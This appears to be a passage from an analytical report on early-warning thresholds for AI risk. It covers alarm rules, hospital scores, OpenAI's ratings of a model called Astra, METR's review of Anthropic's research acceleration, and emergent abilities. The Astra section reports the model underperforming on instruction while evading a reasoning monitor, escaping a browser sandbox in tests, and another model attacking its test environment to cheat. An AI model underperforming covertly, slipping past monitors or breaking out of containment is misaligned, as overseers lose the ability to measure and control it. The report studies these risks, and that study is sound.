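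Adding indicators makes this worse, so a small, well-chosen set is much easier to test than a long list. T² can't be calculated unless there are more past readings than indicators, and a set of p indicators has p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances to estimate. That comes to 105 for the fourteen metrics of AI research automation that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose.

A reasonable minimum is 20 independent readings for a T² chart of two indicators, and 50 for a T² chart of five indicators or for a cointegration monitor. With quarterly data, collecting 20 readings would take 5 years and collecting 50 would take more than 12. Monthly data would shorten these times to under 2 years and just over 4 years, but only if each month brought new measurements.

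AI companies could collect readings faster by testing their internal models every week, but those readings would overlap heavily. If each week's result had a correlation of 0.8 with the previous week's, 50 weekly readings would estimate the average about as precisely as five or six independent ones.

More readings wouldn't solve the problem of steady growth either. To solve it, developers would need to train models of several sizes with the same methods, repeat this as their methods change, and report the compute and the scores on a fixed set of tests. Compute would then vary at each date, so analysts could separate its effect from that of time. The LLaMA families that Ho and colleagues used are a small example of such data.

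## The case for separate triggers and votes

A T² chart needs years of readings to show how the indicators normally move together. An observer can avoid this requirement by giving each indicator its own threshold and stating how many thresholds must be crossed to raise an alarm.

Supporters of this design also object to combining dangers that need different responses. If a model is good at hacking, a company might limit who can use it for security work, whereas it might filter questions about viruses if the model is good at biology. Separate alarms show which response is needed, which a jump in an average can't do. Separate thresholds need no weights, although a threshold that is hard to reach reduces an indicator's influence, much as a low weight would.

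### Any one trigger or three out of ten

Suppose a regulator watches ten indicators, and each has a 5 percent chance of crossing its threshold by accident in any round of measurements. If these accidents are independent, the chance that no indicator crosses is 0.95^10, or 60 percent. A rule that raises the alarm when any one indicator crosses therefore gives a false alarm in 40 percent of rounds. With four rounds a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 87 percent.

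A k-of-n rule reduces this by requiring several crossings at once. If each indicator crosses with probability p, the chance of an alarm is:

P(at least k crossings) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j indicators out of n. If ten independent indicators each have a 5 percent chance of crossing their thresholds, the chance that at least three cross is 1.2 percent.

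How often a rule catches a real danger depends on how many indicators the danger affects. In the table, a broad danger affects all ten indicators and gives each a 50 percent chance of crossing its threshold. A narrow danger affects only one indicator and gives it a 90 percent chance, while each of the other nine still has a 5 percent chance of crossing by accident.

| Alarm rule | False alarms | Alarms in a broad danger | Alarms in a narrow danger |
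| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of ten | 40% | 99.9% | 94% |
| Two of ten | 8.6% | 98.9% | 34% |
| Three of ten | 1.2% | 94.5% | 6.5% |
| Any one of ten, with stricter thresholds | 1.2% | 57% | 46% |
| Average of all ten | 1.2% | 99.8% | 8.9% |

The last two rows assume normally distributed readings, with thresholds that match the false alarm rate of the three-of-ten rule.

Voting works well for a broad danger. Requiring three crossings instead of one cuts false alarms by a factor of about 35 and lowers the detection rate by only five percentage points. But the three-of-ten rule nearly always misses a narrow danger, because at least two unaffected indicators would have to cross by chance in the same round.

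The any-one-trigger rule reaches 94 percent partly because it goes off so often even when there is no danger. To cut its false alarms to 1.2 percent, the regulator would have to tighten each threshold until an indicator crossed it by chance only about 0.12 percent of the time. The rule would then catch 46 percent of narrow dangers, still seven times as many as the vote, but only 57 percent of broad ones.

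The average does slightly better than the vote against both dangers because it uses the size of each reading, while the vote records only whether each reading crossed a line. The vote is safer when one reading is badly wrong. In this example, the average triggers an alarm at 0.72 standard deviations above normal, so one reading that is 7.2 standard deviations too high can trigger it even if the other nine are normal. Leaked test questions could cause such an error. The vote would count the error as only one crossing, but it would count a real leap in one skill the same way.

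Correlated errors narrow the gap between the two rules' false alarm rates. Suppose half of each indicator's false crossings come from a shared fault that affects all ten at once, such as a bug in the testing software. The rate for the any-one-trigger rule falls from 40 to 25 percent, while the rate for the three-of-ten rule rises from 1.2 to 2.7 percent. If every error were shared, the ten indicators would behave like one, and both rules would have a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

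Shared misses weaken a vote in the same way. If all ten indicators detect a broad danger together or miss it together, the three-of-ten rule catches it 50 percent of the time, compared with 94.5 percent if they miss independently. A benchmark, an incident count and a productivity study therefore make a better set of votes than three similar benchmarks.

### Hospital early-warning scores

The best evidence on how these rules compare in practice comes from hospitals, where nurses measure the same vital signs in thousands of patients and it is usually clear within a day who got worse.

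The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians introduced in 2012, combines a composite score with an any-one-trigger rule. Staff give points for breathing rate, blood oxygen, use of extra oxygen, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and consciousness. A normal reading gets 0 points and a very abnormal one gets 3, except that extra oxygen gets at most 2. *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) sets out the current version, in which a total of 5 or 6 requires an urgent response and a total of 7 or more brings in staff with critical care skills. A score of 3 for any one sign also requires an urgent response from the ward, even if the total is below 5.

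For example, a patient with a breathing rate of 26 and no other abnormal sign scores 3, which triggers the single-sign rule but not the total-score rule. Another patient has a breathing rate of 22 (2 points), a pulse of 100 (1 point) and a temperature of 38.5°C (1 point). These signs trigger neither NEWS rule, but they would trigger a vote that required three abnormal signs.

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, tested whether the single-sign rule was useful. They checked which of 942,887 sets of readings from Portsmouth hospitals were followed within 24 hours by death, cardiac arrest or an unexpected move to intensive care.

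| Rule for calling a doctor | Calls a day | Bad outcomes detected in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total of 5 or more | 220 | 2.99 a day (93.6%) |
| Total of 5 or more, or any sign scoring 3 | 307 | 3.08 a day (96.3%) |

The single-sign rule increased calls by 40 percent and detection by 3 percent. That is nearly 1,000 extra calls for each additional outcome detected, compared with about 74 calls per outcome for the total alone. But it caught about two-fifths of the outcomes that the total missed. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on what doctors would otherwise do with their time and whether they start to ignore the calls.

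Jarvis and colleagues found that patients whose total of 3 came from a single sign had about a quarter of the risk of patients with a total of 5. Their data may understate the danger of a single extreme sign, because staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and one alarming reading may have led to earlier treatment. Some of the researchers had financial ties to the company behind the software that recorded the readings.

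They suggest keeping single-sign triggers but setting them at more extreme values. A regulator could do the same with the ten indicators in the earlier example, using the three-of-ten vote together with stricter single thresholds. The combined rule would raise false alarms in at most 2.3 percent of rounds and catch at least 94.5 percent of broad dangers and 46 percent of narrow ones.

In *Can binary early warning scores perform as well*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues tested something very close to a vote. They replaced the points in NEWS with 0 for a normal sign and 1 for an abnormal one, and set the threshold for calling for help at three out of seven. In about 1.56 million sets of readings, this version gave a warning before 93.05 percent of bad outcomes, compared with 92.57 percent for a NEWS total of 5. That difference could easily be chance, but the simplified score triggered on 15 percent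 more readings. It also ranked patients by risk better than the standard versions of the 35 other scoring systems in the study. Most of the useful information therefore seems to come from which signs are abnormal rather than how abnormal they are.

Results from other hospitals vary. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, adding a single-sign trigger on a 24-bed ward for older patients found one more event every ten days and raised about 14 more alarms in that time, 13 of them false. That is far fewer false alarms per extra event than in Portsmouth, though the study counted four types of clinical event in a frailer group of patients. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* used data from California and Illinois and found that NEWS identified patients at risk better than its rivals, including Between the Flags, an Australian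 system built around single signs. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* favors its single-sign system, citing a lower activation threshold and a broader clinical scope. But a lower threshold will catch more patients under almost any design, so that advantage doesn't show that single signs are more informative.

Too many alarms can also make staff stop trusting the system. Mylrea Lowndes, Mercer and Robinson (2014), in *Abandoning the National Early Warning Score in our district general hospital*, report that NEWS led to many more calls than staff at their hospital in Torquay thought necessary, and that the resulting loss of faith was potentially dangerous. They checked 46 patients whom NEWS rated as high risk. A related score rated 10 of them lower, and the doctors had no concerns about any of those 10. The check was small and relied on the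 doctors' own judgement.

Even an accurate alarm may not help patients. The SEWS paper cites a 2021 Cochrane review, which concluded that early-warning scores and rapid response teams may make little or no difference to hospital deaths or unplanned intensive care admissions. The Portsmouth studies measured how well the rules predicted bad outcomes, but not whether using the rules prevented them.

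### OpenAI's thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses an any-one-trigger rule. It rates models separately on cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level or the more serious Critical level in any category requires safeguards, regardless of its other ratings.

A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

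In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made Astra the first model with a Critical rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates it High for biological and chemical risks and below High for self-improvement.

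An average would have hidden the difference between these ratings. If a rating below High counts as 0, High as 1 and Critical as 2, Astra's average is 1, the same as a model rated High in all three categories. A rule that required two Critical ratings would not have raised an alarm either.

The one Critical rating was enough to require stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, isolated its work more strictly and monitored all its use of tools. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computation for the new monitoring at about 20 percent. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks,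 including some unrelated to security.

The rating also took more judgement than a numerical threshold would, because someone had to decide whether the evidence matched the written description of Critical. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

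For biology, OpenAI's method is closer to a vote. Four tests, each with a threshold based on expert performance, provide evidence on whether a model has reached the High level. The adjusted scores count refusals as correct answers, in case the model could have answered correctly.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
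| Fixing published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI treated Astra as High, as a precaution, because three of its four adjusted scores were above their thresholds. Only two of the raw scores were. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated. All four tests concern practical laboratory knowledge, so their errors are probably correlated, and three crossings are weaker evidence than they would be from independent tests. Astra did not reach the Critical threshold on any of four other tests, which cover more advanced biological design.

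A model that deliberately did badly could cause many tests to miss the same problem. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would underperform on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

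### Risks outside the capability thresholds

Critics argue that company frameworks pay too much attention to what a model can do and too little to other influences on risk. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds depend on capability, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm a model is likely to cause. The same model could therefore be rated High by OpenAI without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's policy has had no cybersecurity threshold since its February 2026 revision.

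They propose estimating harm for each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10 percent succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 15 percent, the total becomes $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the company releases the model. If restricted access cuts people's exposure to a tenth of its level under public access, the added harm falls to $20 million. A capability threshold gives the same alarm under either type of access. Most of these quantities are hard to estimate, however. Anterola and colleagues call their cybersecurity values illustrative and found too little evidence to set a figure for biology.

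A capability rating also doesn't show how a model tends to behave. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. Astra also played no part in the July attack on Hugging Face, so the agents that carried it out were ones OpenAI had not rated Critical.

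*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends pairing each risk indicator with an indicator of how strong the safeguards are. If a model crosses a risk threshold and its safeguards don't meet the matching standard, the company should pause development or deployment. The study, by SaferAI, assessed 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18 percent. Most companies scored near zero on finding risks they had not already identified. That is a particular problem for a rule that raises an alarm when any one trigger is met, because it can't respond to a danger that has no trigger.

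Astra is an example of such a gap. Its reasoning became harder to monitor, and in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute it followed instructions about what to include in its reasoning 93 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the three Preparedness categories directly covers this change. OpenAI did track it, however, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that consider a model's access and safeguards as well as its capabilities.

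OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits on capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a company would have to show that it could monitor a model before taking it past the first limit. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. That would bring a general capability score back into the alarm rule. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

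## Does averaging hide a change? Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic is the best-documented case for testing whether averages hide important changes. The company tracks its progress with a composite index and has a threshold for dangerously fast progress. In 2026 it let outside researchers examine its internal data.

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to its models' capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

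1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The first condition is an alarm on a composite score. The second is a divergence test because it requires capability to grow faster than extra chips and staff can explain. If Anthropic doubled its pace of progress by buying far more chips, it would meet the first condition but not the second. If AI took over much of the research just as chips became scarce, the pace might not double, and the doubling threshold would miss the change.

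### From Mythos Preview to the August report

Anthropic measures its progress with the AECI, an internal version of the ECI that includes its own benchmarks and unreleased models. In April 2026, it reported AECI slope ratios in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The new model was far above the old trend. The title of Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* implies more than four times the usual pace. Anterola and colleagues got a lower figure, 2.66, with their rate rule.

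Forecasting AI Futures gives two reasons for caution. Leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. If extra compute produced the jump, progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend. Anthropic might also tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with independent tests.

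The next result seemed to support the first explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 returned close to the earlier Opus trend. Tracking only Opus models would have shown no acceleration, while tracking Anthropic's best model of any size would have shown a large one. Adding a larger tier can raise the frontier even if every tier improves at its usual pace. But this result couldn't rule out an acceleration caused by AI, because any help from Mythos would show mainly in later models.

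In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that help from AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Benzinga (2026), it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

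METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but because the threshold was fixed at two, Anthropic could give the public the more comforting description.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

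This was METR's second critical review of the year. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, wording and coarse questions.

### METR's measurement

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic on a fuller investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates their effort as equal to about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

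Anthropic also supplied scores for models it had never released, which METR did not test itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. According to Brinsa, METR placed them on the same timeline as public models by using the date when most employees got access.

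METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

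The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that it doesn't account for the choice of models, and that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 (almost no change) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling). METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Critics raised the same problem with the ECI's scale.

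METR's overall judgement also drew on other internal evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

| Source | Estimated acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| Anterola and colleagues, for Mythos Preview | 2.66× |
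| Anthropic's private August report | Just under 2× |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5× |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7× |
| METR, Anthropic's models, November | 1.9× |
| METR, all developers' models, November | 1.4× |

These figures do not form a trend, because their methods and baselines differ. For example, the first measures the rise to a single model, while METR fitted a line to a year of models.

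A jump followed by a smaller acceleration could also explain much of the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to help redraw METR's published chart. The redrawn chart shows Anthropic's recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. dprkay agrees with METR that a jump at Mythos can't explain everything, but finds that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one, or about 25 points a year, also fits the data quite well. This comparison was visual, not a formal test. METR's account implies that Anthropic has nearly doubled its pace, whereas under dprkay's, part of the year's gain came from a single jump that may not recur, and the continuing pace is well below the threshold.

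### What caused the acceleration

METR's evidence on the second condition is harder to judge from outside. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of AI's share.

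METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. That check could have shown whether capabilities research was getting a larger share.

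Staff estimated a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls in October, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster company progress.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that such a large effect on researchers may still be consistent with a doubled pace. Faster research speeds up only the part of progress that comes from better algorithms. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour:

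algorithmic pace = √(researcher speed-up)

Ho and colleagues' split of an ordinary year's progress (0.27 from compute and 0.30 from efficiency) provides a way to check what this implies. If the growth of compute stays the same, the total pace is:

overall pace = (0.27 + 0.30 × algorithmic pace) / 0.57

| Researcher speed-up | Algorithmic pace | Overall pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
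| 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 8.4× | 2.9× | 2× |
| 12× | 3.5× | 2.3× |

Cotra estimates that researchers may need to be about 10 times as fast, because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. She finds it striking that this is close to the staff's answer, though that answer comes from a poll that METR hardly trusts. Her model is also rough, and it assumes that AI has doubled progress, so it can't be independent evidence of the doubling.

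Other estimates vary widely. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa's colleagues at METR partly disagree. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic would gain as much from AI as from employees doing everything four times as fast.

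### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its planned share sale, the company wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The disagreement depends partly on what is being doubled.

METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20 percent above METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 when measured against that rate.

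Anthropic's public statement in August made a different comparison, between research with AI and research without it. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, other factors account for 0.18. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, so AI would be making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 / 1.18). A company could therefore accept all of METR's main figures and still deny that AI has doubled its progress.

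These calculations treat the 1.9 and the 80 percent as more precise than they are. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of the threshold under any of these definitions. But the policy's test is whether the cause is plausible, and it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. For an early warning with that wording, Cotra's reading seems more natural.

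Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes would help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis and an account of where the company stands under the scaling policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement.

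### Where an acceleration can disappear

The AECI is an average, and it still showed an acceleration. But the same acceleration can shrink or disappear in a broader average or an incomplete record.

Averaging over developers has the most obvious effect. If one of four equally weighted companies doubles its pace and the others don't change, the average pace rises by only 25 percent. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, though averaging may not be why. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The better guide to Anthropic's progress would be 1.4 under the first explanation and presumably 1.9 under the second.

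An industry average can also speed up when no company does. Todd (2026) notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate moved towards tenfold, even though each company's rate was roughly steady. Someone who sees a change in a pooled trend therefore needs to check each company before deciding what happened.

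Leaving out unreleased models hides recent progress. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic making one large step with Mythos and then continuing at its old pace. The internal models are not consistent with that account. Infobae reports that new unreleased models are also why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card.

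Leaving out unreleased models matters most when the danger comes from AI speeding up research, because an unreleased model can already be helping to build its successor. An alarm based on public releases would then go off only after the model had started to affect the research. Tracking unreleased models requires access that outsiders rarely get, though it may not require new theory or statistics.

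Averaging over skills can hide a sudden gain in one field. In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI systems were improving on its cybersecurity tasks faster than their earlier trend, while the general ECI stayed close to its usual pace. The ECI includes almost no security benchmarks, so it could hardly have shown the change. Even in an index that gave security 5 percent of the weight, a fivefold acceleration in security alone would raise the overall pace by only 20 percent, and doubling the overall pace would require security to improve 21 times as fast as usual.

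Epoch AI has found a milder version of the same problem in public benchmark data. After general capability, the next largest pattern in the scores is that some models are good at agentic tasks, which involve using tools over many steps, but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI calls this pattern "Claudiness" because Claude models show it strongly. Two indices with different mixes of tests could therefore give different rates of improvement for Anthropic, even if both used accurate scores. An index with many agentic tasks would make progress in Anthropic's strongest areas look more general than it is.

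The AECI is also a poor measure of skills that its benchmarks can't grade. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement. Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and miss the messiness of real work. He relies mostly on data from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released comparably detailed data.

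The Anthropic case therefore only partly supports the critics of averaging. The composite score showed a likely acceleration when it covered the right company and its internal models, but to identify the cause, METR needed separate data on compute, hiring and the use of AI. The spring cybersecurity results support the critics more strongly, because a gain in one dangerous skill barely affected the general score.

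### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The next few models should help to distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration. If Anthropic returned to its old pace, the AECI would rise by about 15 points in a year instead of 29. Two AECI scores with errors of about 2 points each would be enough to show that difference in pace within about six months. It would take much longer to tell METR's 29 points a year from dprkay's 25, and would require many models and a scale that both sides trusted.

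Anthropic could make the measurement easier to check by publishing scores on each benchmark and the date employees first used each model. Other researchers could then hold the benchmarks fixed, try different assumptions about difficulty and leave out one skill at a time. If the acceleration stayed close to 2 in every version, the choice of average would no longer convincingly explain it. If it depended on a few coding benchmarks, Anthropic might be improving quickly in a narrow field. Delaying publication could reduce the commercial cost but would also make the data less useful as a warning.

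METR has continued to test public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on skills that matter for AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Such tests provide a check independent of Anthropic's own benchmarks, but they don't cover any models the company uses only internally.

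Identifying the cause would take different evidence. An evaluator could compare teams doing the same research tasks with and without AI help, keep their compute for experiments constant, and count the useful improvements each group found. Anthropic would also have to show the evaluator how it divides compute and staff between projects. If AI-assisted teams found far more improvements with the same resources, that would support METR's guess about the cause. If they only wrote more code or ran more experiments, hiring or a larger share of compute would become the more likely explanation.

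## Smooth training loss and abrupt gains on tasks

The best-known gap in language model data is between pretraining loss and scores on particular tasks. As developers add compute, the loss falls smoothly, but a task score may stay at chance level across several model sizes and then climb quickly. Some researchers conclude that AI systems can gain skills without warning. Others think the scoring method creates the jump, which would make this gap one of the artefacts that critics of the divergence approach complain about.

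### Why the loss is so regular

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10 percent gives 2.3. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over all the tokens.

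With the amount of training text held fixed, this average follows a simple scaling law:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), L∞ is a floor that no model can get below, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Each doubling of N removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. Similar curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

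Averaging probably helps explain why training loss falls so smoothly. One hypothesis is that predicting text takes many small skills, and that larger models have room for more of them. A model might acquire each skill suddenly, but the loss averaged over thousands of skills would still fall smoothly. Averaging also hides gains in rare skills. If one kind of text makes up 0.1 percent of the training data and the loss on it falls from 2 to 1, the overall loss falls by only 0.001.

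### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected published results from several model families and looked for the training compute at which scores rose clearly above chance.

| Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Model |
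| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10^22 | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| MMLU | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM, 540 billion |

The last row shows how a flat score can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model failed the Word in Context benchmark, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with about eight times as much compute and no major design change.

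These compute figures depend on the training data as well as the task. LLaMA-13B later beat the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with less compute, because Meta had trained it on more text and filtered the data better.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, one wrong step spoils the answer, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task 0.5 percent of the time (0.9^50). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. In the table below, the error rate per step halves with each row.

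| Success per step | 5-step task | 50-step task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 7.7% |
| 97.5% | 88% | 28% |
| 98.75% | 94% | 53% |

If the error rate falls as a power of compute, each row takes the same multiple of the previous row's compute to reach. The improvement per step is regular, yet the 50-step score barely changes for two rows and then rises sharply.

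Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring accounts for many of the reported jumps. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only exact answers as correct, scores on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the models improved gradually with size.

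They also used more test questions, and then even the smallest models did better than chance. A small test can easily miss this, because a model with a 0.5 percent success rate has about a 60 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that an earlier hand count had found there. That many tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families make nearly 90,000 combinations, so a few would probably jump by chance alone. The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image models by counting a reconstructed image as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

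Schaeffer told HAI, Stanford's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper's claim is more cautious and does not rule out that some abilities emerge abruptly. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

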